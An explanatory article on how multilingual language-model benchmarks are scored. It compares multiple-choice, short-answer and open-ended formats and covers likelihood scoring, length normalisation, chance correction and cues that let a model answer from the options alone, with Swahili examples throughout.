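# Multiple-choice accuracy, exact match, F1 and generation quality in the multilingual testing of language models

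## What a multilingual test measures and how answers can be collected

A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. Researchers and developers compare such models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can test different models and compare the scores. A multilingual benchmark has items in several languages and usually gives one score per language, for example 88% in English and 61% in Swahili.

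If the items were multiple-choice questions, the model scored 61% without having to write any Swahili, so the score doesn't measure how well it writes the language. Yet people who use a model in Swahili mostly want it to write something, such as a letter, an explanation or a summary. In *Déjà Vu*, a critique of how laboratories test multilingual models, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) call the ability to generate text key in real applications, and consider the older classification tests unreliable predictors of it. What one may conclude about a model's ability in a language therefore depends on the kind of score.

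### Resource level

The resource level of a language is the amount of text and data that exists in it for training models. This varies greatly between languages, and English has the most. According to *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), African languages make up well under one per cent of the identified content of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

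Nobody can count all the text in a language, so researchers use proxies for the amount. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) uses the number of Wikipedia documents. Others use the classes that Pratik Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, which group languages by the data available for them. Such proxies track performance. When Chang and Bafna had models translate single words, the models scored far lower on most languages with few Wikipedia documents than on those with many. Scores rose steeply with document count in the middle range, but little near the top.

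Current models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which used the same passages in each language, found that scores generally fell further below English in lower-resource languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and the largest gap, 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English but had smaller gaps. The cause is uncertain because low-resource languages also tend to differ from English in script and family, and a model's vocabulary often splits their words into more pieces. Any of these could account for part of the gap.

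### Translated and natively written items

A parallel benchmark lets testers compare languages by using the same items in each, usually translated from English by people or machines. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) present the best-known large example, with 900 four-option questions on 488 short passages, each in 122 language variants. They wrote the questions in English and had people translate them. In one passage, most insects can fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide. The question is what this ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. If a model gets this right in English and wrong in Khmer, it has at least been given the same question in both languages.

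Translating a test can favour some models over others, because translated text tends to keep the phrasing and structure of its source, which linguists call translationese. For *FIN-bench-v2*, a Finnish test suite, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on different collections of text to find out which tests were informative. The model trained only on text translated from English beat the models trained on Finnish written by people. The researchers suspect this happened because most of the tests were also translations and probably shared the style of that model's training data. Of the twelve tests they kept, only one, on sentiment, consists of text that people wrote in Finnish.

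A translated test also keeps the content of the original items. *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, includes a four-option question in Swahili about what happens if you fly the American flag at night. The correct option is that nothing happens, but OpenAI's o1-preview chose the option that doing so disrespects the flag. This error probably has little to do with Swahili.

Natively written items, which speakers compose in the language from the start, avoid most of this. *KenSwQuAD* (2022) has questions on original Swahili stories. Kylliäinen (2022) created *WikiQA-100-fi*, a set of 100 questions on Finnish Wikipedia articles, originally to test models trained mostly on automatically translated questions. But because the questions differ between the two sets, nobody can say whether 70% on the Finnish set is better or worse than 70% on the Swahili one.

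### What an item demands of a model

Understanding a language means working out what text in it means, and production means expressing a meaning in correct text. Both differ from factual knowledge and reasoning, which a model may have learned almost entirely from English.

A single item usually needs several of these at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. The insect question mostly needs understanding, because Bandarkar and colleagues deliberately excluded questions that require outside knowledge or several steps of inference. The flag question needs understanding and a piece of American lore. An arithmetic problem in Swahili needs understanding and calculation, and also production if the model must explain its working in Swahili.

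Knowing facts about a language is a separate ability. Lelièvre and colleagues use questions in English to test whether models know what a primary-school teacher of Kiswahili (Swahili) would know. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters d and h represent in the written word *fedha*; the answer is one. The strongest models exceed 90%. Among models small enough for a phone or tablet, the best reached 91.7% on the English version of the test but only 51.9% on the Kiswahili one. Lelièvre and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of retrieval. Writing a suitable reading exercise for a child requires more than retrieval, so even a high score would not establish that a model can do it.

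Chang and Bafna try to measure understanding and production separately, word by word. They treat translating a word into English as a sign that the model understands it, and translating from English into that word as a sign that the model can produce it. They tested six openly available models, all fairly small by present standards. Scores were higher for understanding, so a model may recognise a word that it cannot produce. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, though, because Chang and Bafna accepted synonyms for answers in English but could not do so for the low-resource languages, for which they had no synonym dictionaries.

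Whether understanding or generation limits a model more seems to depend on the task. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the gap between languages in mathematical reasoning to failures of understanding, with generation contributing little. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) studies word translation between many pairs of languages and attributes much of the failure to generation, because the model often arrives internally at the right concept but fails to express it in the target language. Such failures made up more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya 23 and in 78% for Llama 3.1. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number, which is much the same in every language and so leaves little room for errors in generation.

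### Three ways of collecting an answer

The tester largely decides how much a model has to produce. The model can pick an option, give a short answer that someone can check, or write freely. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) sort their evaluations roughly this way in *The Art of Asking*. They translated English prompts into 12 languages, rewrote them to be more natural, more local or more difficult, and trained models on the results. They then evaluated the models to find out what the rewriting had improved.

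Their "discriminative" tests are multiple-choice questions, some from local exams and some translated from English. They use these tests mainly to look for gaps in knowledge between languages.

The "close-ended generative" tests, translation and school mathematics, have reference answers, which are answers or texts that people have written or approved and that the scorer compares with the model's output. This keeps the score precise while covering more than a single letter of output. The output may be fairly long, such as a translated sentence, or short, as in short-answer questions, which the model answers in its own words with a name, number, date or phrase.

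Mora and colleagues cared most about "open-ended generative" tests, such as creative writing prompts. In these tests, a model writes a longer text for which many different outputs would be good, so comparing its output with one reference answer reveals little about quality. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, choose the better of two outputs.

The test format affected whether the benefit of rewriting the prompts was visible. Rewriting them for naturalness alone barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 52.5% to 53.1% on one test and from 47.0% to 46.9% on the other. But GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's creative writing to that of the model trained on plain translations in 63.8% of comparisons.

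Kytöniemi and colleagues distinguish multiple-choice from generative tests by what the scorer works on. In their multiple-choice tests, the software computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the most likely one as the model's answer, so the model writes nothing. This method is known as likelihood scoring.

### One Swahili passage in all three formats

Examiners of human learners face the same choice. Pearson's *International GCSE Swahili (9-1) Sample Assessment Materials* (2017), for a school qualification, test reading in one section, where single words are acceptable answers, and writing in another. One reading passage is about Siti, who grew up in Zanzibar and learned to swim at 24. Near the end, readers learn that she *ameamua kuwa mwalimu wa kuogelea*, "has decided to become a swimming teacher". One task is to fill in *kazi mpya ya Siti*, "Siti's new job".

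Suppose a tester turns this into a multiple-choice item with the options (A) *mvuvi*, fisher; (B) *nahodha*, ship's captain; (C) *mwalimu wa kuogelea*, swimming teacher; and (D) *mjenzi*, builder. *AfroBench* (2023), another benchmark for African languages, has suitable wordings for the instruction, such as "Please choose the correct answer from the options above". The model has to connect the question with the right sentence and rank C above the rest. The scorer receives only the letter C or four probabilities. A program that matched strings would also get full marks without any Swahili, because *mwalimu wa kuogelea* appears word for word in the passage and the other options do not. Bandarkar and colleagues screened their questions for such giveaways. On the final set, a simple model given only which words occurred, without their order, scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%.

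Without the options, the item becomes a short-answer question. *AfroBench* has a prompt for this too: "Respond with the briefest span that includes the answer from the context." The model must find where the answer begins and ends, and output three Swahili words. The scorer compares those words with the reference answer, for instance by exact match, which requires the two to be identical after some tidying, or by F1, which gives credit for shared words. *Anafundisha kuogelea*, "she teaches swimming", would be a sensible reply but would score poorly under both rules. Even a fully correct reply is weak evidence that the model can produce Swahili, because the model can copy it from the passage. *KenSwQuAD* makes copying harder by including, for each story, a question that needs some reasoning beyond the text.

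The tester could also ask for a short notice in Swahili telling parents in the village about Siti's lessons. The model then has to choose what to say and which words to use, put each word in the right form and order, and use a tone that suits a notice. The scorer sees a whole text, which a person or another model has to judge because many different notices would be acceptable.

A model writing in Swahili has many chances to make grammatical errors. Nouns belong to classes, and the verb needs a marker that agrees with the class of its subject. *Nominal Class Assignment in Swahili* (2024) gives the examples of *mtoto*, "child", which takes the verb marker *a-*, and *kitabu*, "book", which takes *ki-*. "Siti teaches the girls of her village" is *Siti anawafundisha wasichana wa kijiji chake*. A weak model might write *Siti kinawafundisha wasichana wa kijiji yake*, where the verb has the marker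 for the class of *kitabu* and *yake*, "her", does not agree with *kijiji*, "village". A Swahili speaker would understand this sentence but would not consider it fit to publish. The same model could still choose C in a multiple-choice question, or copy out *mwalimu wa kuogelea*, and get full marks both times.

That faulty sentence is invented, but researchers do find similar errors in languages with little training text. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), on a language of southern India, classifies the errors in 200 responses and reports overgeneralised word forms at 22%, faulty verb agreement at 18% and inconsistent case markers at 15%. For Swahili, Kenya's AI safety institute reports many answers that mixed in English, in its contribution to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). A multiple-choice test cannot detect such errors when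 the model answers only with a letter from A to D.

Free writing can hide failures as well. A model could announce in faultless prose that Siti has become a fisher, and a judge who looked only at the language would mark it highly. *M-GATE* (2026) found that most models translated competently in well-resourced languages, but the same models were near chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and they erred mainly by accepting faulty ones. A model that writes a language fluently may therefore correct a pupil's essay in it poorly.

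## How a multiple-choice answer becomes an accuracy score

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option from a fixed list. A model that picks correctly on 549 of 900 questions scores 61%. Before scoring, the tester has to decide what counts as the model's pick. The three common ways of doing this can give different picks for the same model and question.

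Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by selecting a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. A tester can therefore either read the probabilities directly or let the model write.

### Three ways to read off the model's pick

In the four-option question about Siti's new job, the correct answer is C, swimming teacher. The tester can put the passage, the question and the lettered options into the prompt and end it with *Jibu:* ("Answer:"). The software then looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the letter with the highest. If C has 0.5 and no other letter has more than 0.2, it picks C. Many models' vocabularies have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it, and the score can depend on which one the software looks up.

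The tester can also leave the options out of the prompt. The software then adds each option to the question and computes how probable the option's full text is as a continuation. Researchers call this the cloze format. It suits models with little training, because they don't need to have learned what lettered options are for. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024), a project to find informative tests in nine languages, used the cloze format for small models early in training. It used lettered options only for finished models, which had generally been trained enough to answer by letter.

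Some fully trained models may also be unable to handle the lettered format. Sarvam-2B, which specialises in Telugu, and Typhoon-v1.5-8B, which specialises in Thai, did very well in Hugging Face's tests on questions that required a written answer. On lettered questions about knowledge and reasoning, such specialised models often scored close to chance. Hugging Face suggests that they may have had too little training to handle the format, or that broader models benefit from having seen more English. If the first explanation is right, a low score on lettered questions is weak evidence that a model is bad at Telugu.

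Third, the tester can have the model write a reply and use software to extract the answer letter. This comes closest to ordinary use, and it also works for commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities. But extraction can fail if the model writes out an option without its letter, discusses two options without choosing, or reaches its output limit before it answers.

The tester then has to decide how to count replies that the software cannot parse. Anthropic left them out of the score, according to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and gives 10 unparsable replies. Its accuracy is 60% if those replies count as wrong and 67% if the tester drops them. Dropping them is reasonable if the extraction software is at fault. However, a model may well produce more such replies in the languages it handles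 worst, and then dropping them raises its scores in those languages. Readers can judge this only if the tester reports the number of replies dropped in each language.

Published comparisons sometimes mix the methods. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates 12 English tests to cover 61 languages in total. It scores GPT-4o on written answers, but most of its scores for open models come from the probabilities of the option texts. On MMLU, a test with exam-style questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4o averaged 70.0% across languages and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 36.5%. Han and colleagues point out that the protocols differ. This difference probably accounts for a good part of the gap, since Gemma reached only 41.3% even in English.

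### Likelihood scoring and the length of the options

The first two methods are forms of likelihood scoring. With letters, the software only has to compare four numbers. An option text usually has several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given everything before it. Because such products quickly become tiny, software adds up their logarithms instead. For a question q and an option made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

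raw score = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₂ | q, t₁) is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and the option whose score is closest to zero wins. Every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long options tend to lose even when they are right. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

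length-normalised score = raw score / n

Suppose the correct answer, *mwalimu wa kuogelea* ("swimming teacher"), has a log-probability of −8 over 8 tokens, and a wrong answer, *mvuvi* ("fisher"), has −6 over 3 tokens. By raw score the model picks the fisher, which is about seven times as probable (roughly 1 in 400 against 1 in 3,000), and the item is marked wrong. Normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives −6/3 = −2 for the fisher and −8/8 = −1 for the swimming teacher, so the same model now picks the swimming teacher and the item is marked right.

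Averaging over tokens can also favour a long wrong option, because the later tokens of a word or set phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) found that normalisation often over-corrects and introduces a bias towards longer answers. The paper proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which assigns a prior probability to each answer length and uses it to compute the probability of each option. Across the benchmarks tested, this method left less length bias than either usual score, and it needs no extra runs of the model.

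Option length affects scores more in languages whose words split into many tokens. A vocabulary built mostly from English text may encode "fisher" as one token and "swimming teacher" as two, but split the Swahili translations into three and eight. The longer Swahili option then has five extra factors in its raw probability, compared with one in English, and normalisation divides by more unequal numbers. The same item can therefore be more exposed to length effects in Swahili than in English, whether the tester uses raw or normalised scores.

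Dividing by tokens also complicates comparisons between models. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that two models can assign the same probability to every text and still get different token-normalised scores, because they split the text into different tokens. For this reason, EleutherAI's widely used evaluation program doesn't report token-normalised scores. Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, avoids the problem. A Thai character takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one, but this matters little within an item, since the options are usually all in the same script. It would matter more in a Thai question with one option in Latin letters, such as a chemical formula.

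Options also differ in how common they are, so *mvuvi* might get a high probability whatever the question, just because it is a frequent word. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the option's log-probability without the question. Hugging Face compared several such variants of accuracy across its nine languages and found none that was consistently best. Often one variant rose more steadily during training, while another was less noisy. Han and colleagues use plain accuracy for some of their tests and divide by the number of characters for others, including MMLU.

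### Correcting for chance

A model that picks at random still gets some questions right. With k options its expected accuracy, the chance level, is 1/k. The usual correction puts random picking at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 62.5% into (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. The formula assumes that a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest. If it can answer half of them, it gets 50% from that half and, on average, a quarter of the other 50%, which adds up to 62.5%. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a model can answer half of the questions.

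The correction is most useful for comparing or averaging tests with different numbers of options. An accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.25 on a two-option test and 0.58 on a ten-option test. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) used average scores on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi tests to compare collections of training text, and applied the correction before averaging. The small models they trained averaged at most 0.161 in Arabic and 0.089 in Hindi. On a four-option test, these values would correspond to accuracies of 37% and 32%, which look better than they are because random guessing averages 25%.

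Correcting accuracy for chance can make the gap between languages look larger. If a model scores 88% in English and 61% in Swahili on four-option questions, its Swahili score is 69% of its English score. After correction, the scores are 0.84 and 0.48, and the Swahili score is 57% of the English score.

### The same sentences scored in four ways

Measuring the effect of the scoring method requires holding the items fixed. Chen and Jumelet (2026) did this for 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, using 121,305 sentence pairs from MultiBLiMP, a test generated automatically from annotated text. One sentence in each pair is grammatical. The other is the same except for one wrong inflection, so that a verb or participle no longer agrees with its subject. In one English pair, the grammatical sentence is "The points system acts as a guide",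 and the ungrammatical one has "act" instead of "acts". Choosing at random would give an accuracy of 50%.

Three of the four methods compare the probabilities of the two sentences. In the direct method, the sentences stand alone. In the second, each sentence follows a line in English that identifies its language. In the third, that line is written in the language itself. In the fourth, the model must write 1 or 2 in answer to an English question about which sentence is grammatically correct.

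Chen and Jumelet tested six families of open models. Each family has a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which has had further training to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. These are the average accuracies for the largest model in each family, with every language counting equally:

| Method | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
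| Direct probability | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Probability after a line in English | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Probability after a line in the language | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Asked outright | 70.1% | 69.6% |

Base models score about 12 points lower on average when asked outright, but the drop varies widely. The base version of Gemma 4 31B scored 85.6% by direct probability and 84.4% when asked, while Llama 3 8B fell from 80.9% to 54.5%, barely above chance. The gap between the two models is therefore less than 5 points by direct probability and about 30 when they are asked. Llama's knowledge of grammar is the same in both tests, so most of its drop must come from the extra work of comparing two numbered sentences and replying in the required form. Reasoning step by step before answering might improve a model's score, but Chen and Jumelet switched this off where a model offered it.

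Accuracy also rises steeply with resource level. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by the amount of text they have in Common Crawl. By direct probability, the averages were:

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
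| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The lowest group mixes living languages such as Wolof and Bhojpuri with extinct ones such as Gothic and Hittite, and some of its test sets are tiny (Tupinambá has nine pairs). When Chen and Jumelet kept only the 12 languages with the most pairs, the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 3 27B in this group rose from 66.7% to 72.0%, still far below its 98.6% in the top group.

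Post-training lowered direct accuracy at every resource level. Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most, but this depends on a form of chance correction. In percentage points, the lowest group lost the least on average, 2.8 points, and the group above it lost the most, 4.2. Chen and Jumelet instead divide each loss by how far the base model's accuracy was from chance, which is 50%. Gemma 3 27B lost 20.6% of its above-chance accuracy in the lowest group and 7.1% in the top group. This relative measure seems fairer, since a language at 65% has only 15 points to lose before reaching chance, but it is also noisier because it divides by a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.6% figure is 12.8% to 28.1%, which overlaps with that of the next group.

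The drop does not clearly show that post-training damages a model's grammar. The post-trained models received the sentences in chat formatting and the base models received them as bare text, so part of the difference may come from the formatting. Gemma 4 31B lost 9.5 points when scored by direct probability but only 2 when asked outright. After post-training, it scored higher when asked (82.3%) than by direct probability (76.1%). These results also cover only agreement between subject and verb or participle, which is a small part of grammar.

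### Letters, instructions and formats in other languages

Testers working outside English must also choose which letters label the options. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry use Arabic letters in *HELM Arabic*, a public ranking of models on Arabic tests, because this better reflects how people use models in Arabic. Han and colleagues keep A, B, C and D in every language. Latin letters may make the task easier because models have seen many English tests that use them, while Arabic letters keep the whole exchange in the language under test. Only running the same items with both would show how much the choice affects the score.

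The instructions can be in English or in the language of the question. Han and colleagues supply both versions and say that English instructions often improve performance, because models follow instructions better in English. Chen and Jumelet repeat an objection from Wessel Poelman and Miryam de Lhoneux that, with English instructions, the score mixes understanding of the tested language with the ability to carry out a task set in English. In Chen and Jumelet's own results, models scored only about half a point higher on average when the introductory line was in the local language, though the post-trained Gemma 4 31B did 1.7 points better with the English line. These results may understate the effect in ordinary tests, because a one-line introduction gives a model much less to follow than a full set of instructions.

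For low-resource languages, having such a line mattered more. In the lowest-resource group, a proper translation of the line raised the accuracy of post-trained models by an average of 2.8 points over direct probability scoring. Direct probability scoring may therefore underestimate what models can do in these languages.

*MuBench* lets researchers vary all this on the same items. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each item with tags around the instructions, the question and every option, so that software can reassemble the parts with local instructions, with English instructions or in the cloze format. They recommend the cloze format for small models and models early in training, but it doesn't fit every task. For questions on whether one sentence follows from another, the answer ("entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction") is not a natural continuation of the text, so they used lettered-style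 prompts in the local language with ten solved examples.

Each format also has a mixed-language version. In one item, the question is in English, the instructions are in Tagalog, and the options are partly in Chinese and partly in Tagalog. The format comparison Han and colleagues report is between mixed and single-language items. Small models often did better on the mixed items than their average over single languages, apparently because some of the text was in English. This advantage shrank as models grew, and larger models tended to lose accuracy on the mixed items. Testing only with mixed items would therefore show smaller differences between small and large models than testing each language separately.

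### The order of the options

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that when a prompt lists the options together, their order can affect which one the model picks. A model may favour a certain letter or position, especially when it has little other basis for choosing. Suppose a model that cannot read the language always picks A. If A is correct on 40% of the questions, the model scores 40%, and a reader who compares this with the chance level of 25% will credit it with some understanding.

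Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions prevents this. Chen and Jumelet did so when they asked models directly, by putting the grammatical sentence first or second depending on whether it had an odd or even number of characters. A model that always answers 1 then gets about 50%. But balancing doesn't remove the model's preference for a position, so the model still misses questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. To find out how many, the tester has to ask each question several times, with the options in different orders. Scoring each option text separately avoids the problem because the options never appear together, but it brings back the problem of length.

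### Questions that models can answer from the options alone

Chance correction assumes a model that does not understand the question would score 1/k. Chandak and colleagues show that this estimate is often far too low. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used the training part of each test, or half of the items if there was none, and then tested the model on items it had not seen. The last column below applies the chance correction to their results.

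| Test | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The options can reveal the answer in several ways. If three wrong options resemble each other, the correct one stands out. Wrong options written by a language model may also differ in style from a correct option written by a person. The problem seems worse in tests that language models helped to write. On a version of MMLU in which a model wrote the questions and options from documents, the classifier reached 61%.

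Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to find cues in the answer options, and a model that also has the question need not use them. The 41% on MMLU-Pro therefore doesn't mean that the same share of a model's correct answers is worthless. Without this training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the chance level. A better classifier might also find cues that theirs missed.

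Test makers have tried several repairs. In some questions of the original TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, several wrong options paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by avoiding them. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) therefore offers only one correct and one incorrect answer, of similar format and length where possible. This removes the odd one out, but the classifier reached 83% on this version. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Models that merely receive the options in a prompt do worse on the subset, as its makers intended, but the trained classifier did better on it than on the original. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, with a language model supplying the extra wrong ones. This lowered the chance level from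 25% to 10%, but accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

Chandak and colleagues also tried showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it is correct, so that the model cannot compare options. On mathematics problems, the results matched the correctness of the model's freely written answers better than ordinary multiple choice did, but still far from perfectly. They prefer to drop the options and have a second model check the written answer against the reference answer.

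All of these tests are in English, but *MuBench* includes translations of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. A model could probably still spot the odd one out among translated options, but a cue in the wording might disappear in some languages and not in others. Accuracy from the options alone could then differ between languages, even though the benchmark is meant to be parallel. The screening by Bandarkar and colleagues offers some reassurance about their reading test, but a trained language model might find cues that their simple word-based model missed.

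Missing text can easily go unnoticed in a multiple-choice test. In the first version of the *HELM Arabic* ranking, a bug left out the passages that some questions in two of the tests refer to. When Mai and colleagues restored the passages, some scores changed slightly. This doesn't prove that the models had relied on the options, because many questions in those tests have no passage and a model may know an answer without reading one. A tester can run the same check deliberately in any language by removing the passage or the question and measuring how far accuracy falls.

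## Why most multilingual benchmarks use multiple choice

Many benchmark makers choose multiple choice mainly because it lets them test dozens of languages without anyone having to read the model's answers. They choose it even though the score depends on how the tester extracts the model's choice, and a model can sometimes find the answer from the options alone.

### How common the format is

The main inventories of multilingual benchmarks sort them by task, not by answer format, so they show only roughly how many use multiple choice. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain test data in languages other than English. They classed 66.5% of the papers as discriminative (the model usually picks a label or an option), 23.5% as generative (the model writes text) and 10.0% as both.

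Discriminative tasks include much more than exam questions. The most common task was text classification, such as sorting news articles by topic, and some papers had models mark the names in a text. Wu and colleagues also left out translation datasets, and including them would have raised the share of generative tasks. Multiple-choice questions alone therefore probably make up well under two thirds of multilingual benchmarks. Their share may be growing, since question answering and reading comprehension expanded sharply once large language models became common in 2023.

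A later audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), examined 51 benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. It lists 14 of the benchmarks solely under question answering and knowledge, and only one, the Aya Evaluation Suite, solely under text generation. In nearly all of the 14, the model chooses from given answers, though in XQuAD it copies the answer out of a passage. Question answering and knowledge is also the largest category in every region of the world. So it is fair to say that most multilingual tests of knowledge and comprehension are multiple-choice, but the inventories don't establish this for multilingual benchmarks as a whole.

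Translation is the biggest exception, because a model translating into a language has to write in it. Uppadhyay and colleagues count each dataset in each language as one "row". For the languages with the least data, translation makes up 29% of the rows, ahead of sentiment and other classification at 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. But this group has only 178 rows, so 29% is about 50 rows, and a single translation dataset with many languages can supply a lot of them.

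Mathematics is another exception. MGSM consists of 250 school problems that people translated from English into ten languages. The model writes out a solution, but the scorer checks only the final number, so MGSM is about as easy to grade as a multiple-choice test.

Developers of open multilingual models do report results on generative tests. Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed 14 releases and found results for the translation test FLORES-200 in 11, for MGSM in eight and for the summarisation test XLSum in five. Tests of open-ended generation were much rarer. The most popular, a translated set of prompts called Dolly, appeared in three releases, and the others appeared in one each. The survey can't show how common generative tests are compared with multiple-choice tests, because it excluded multiple-choice tests and models whose developers reported no generative results. But Kreutzer and colleagues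 call MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the most popular benchmark for multilingual models, and they attribute this to how easy it seems to score.

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 releases between 2024 and 2026 and got a different result. Developers cited FLORES-200, MGSM and INCLUDE most often, in four releases each, and only INCLUDE is multiple-choice. One possible reason is that several translations of MMLU exist under different names, which would split its count.

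### Grading without speakers of the language

The construction of Belebele shows where multiple choice saves work. Bandarkar and colleagues took their passages from FLORES-200, for which native speakers had already translated English texts from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. Annotators at a language services company wrote questions and options in English over five rounds. After each round, the researchers read a sample and ran statistical checks, such as whether a question could be answered without the passage. They discarded about 20% of the questions from the last round. Translators of the questions and options consulted the translated passage so that the wording would match, and a second person proofread every translation.

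All this took a great deal of skilled labour, but it only had to be done once. A computer can grade each model by comparing the model's 109,800 answers (900 questions in 122 language variants) with the answer key. If the answers were free text and a person needed 30 seconds to grade each one, grading a single model would take 915 hours. The tester would also need readers for every variant, including Sinhala in Latin letters and Bambara, and would need them again for each new model. A language model could grade the answers faster, but its reliability in such languages is uncertain.

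Multiple-choice tests are also easier to repeat because grading them takes little work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an average over ten runs of MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU into 14 languages. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so ten runs in 14 languages produce almost two million answers.

The grading is repeatable, but the score can still change with the prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues gave three small models the German questions from INCLUDE with 12 different instructions, six in English and six in German. Every instruction was to reply with just the letter. Aya Expanse 8B scored between 42.4% and 48.9%, depending on the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the three with one English instruction and last with another. The percentages are consistent with a test of 139 questions, which would have a standard error of about four points, so the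 three models may not differ.

### What survives translation

A multiple-choice benchmark can use one answer key for every language, as long as the translations are sound. In the question about insects that fold back their wings, for example, the option meaning "hiding spaces" is correct in every language. For a short-answer question, someone would have to write a new reference answer in each language and decide which forms of the words to accept. Bandarkar and colleagues chose multiple choice partly for this reason. They considered it the fairest format across languages because tests where the model extracts a stretch of text are more sensitive to differences in word structure.

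Using the same questions in every language also helps researchers find out why scores differ. On Belebele, Llama 2 70B scored 90.9% in English and averaged 47.7% in the other languages. The chat version averaged 44.1% across 91 languages, and 57.1% when software first translated the items into English. Since the questions were the same, most of that difference must come from the model's weaker grasp of the other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that translationese may change an item's difficulty, so scores may not be strictly comparable.

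A translated question can keep its correct answer and still be a poor question for speakers of the language. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in MMLU, whose questions come from English-language sources, and provides a version in 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 of these languages, community contributors did so in 11, and 16 have machine translations. A low score in one of those 16 may therefore partly reflect bad translation.

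Singh and colleagues also had 200 annotators check a sample of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By majority vote, 28% did. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The instructions for one set of questions refer to "moral standards in the US".

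Of the humanities questions, 68% needed such knowledge, compared with only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. The sample has 50 questions from every subject, whatever its size, so the share of such questions in the full test may not be exactly 28%.

The choice of questions also affected the ranking of the 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested. Ranking the models only on culturally sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes from the whole-sample ranking, on average across languages, while ranking them only on the other questions produced 3.4. The gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of culture, because the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one, and the smaller sensitive set gives noisier scores. Still, reporting the two groups separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend, takes no extra work and shows readers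 how much of a score depends on Western knowledge.

### Questions from local exams

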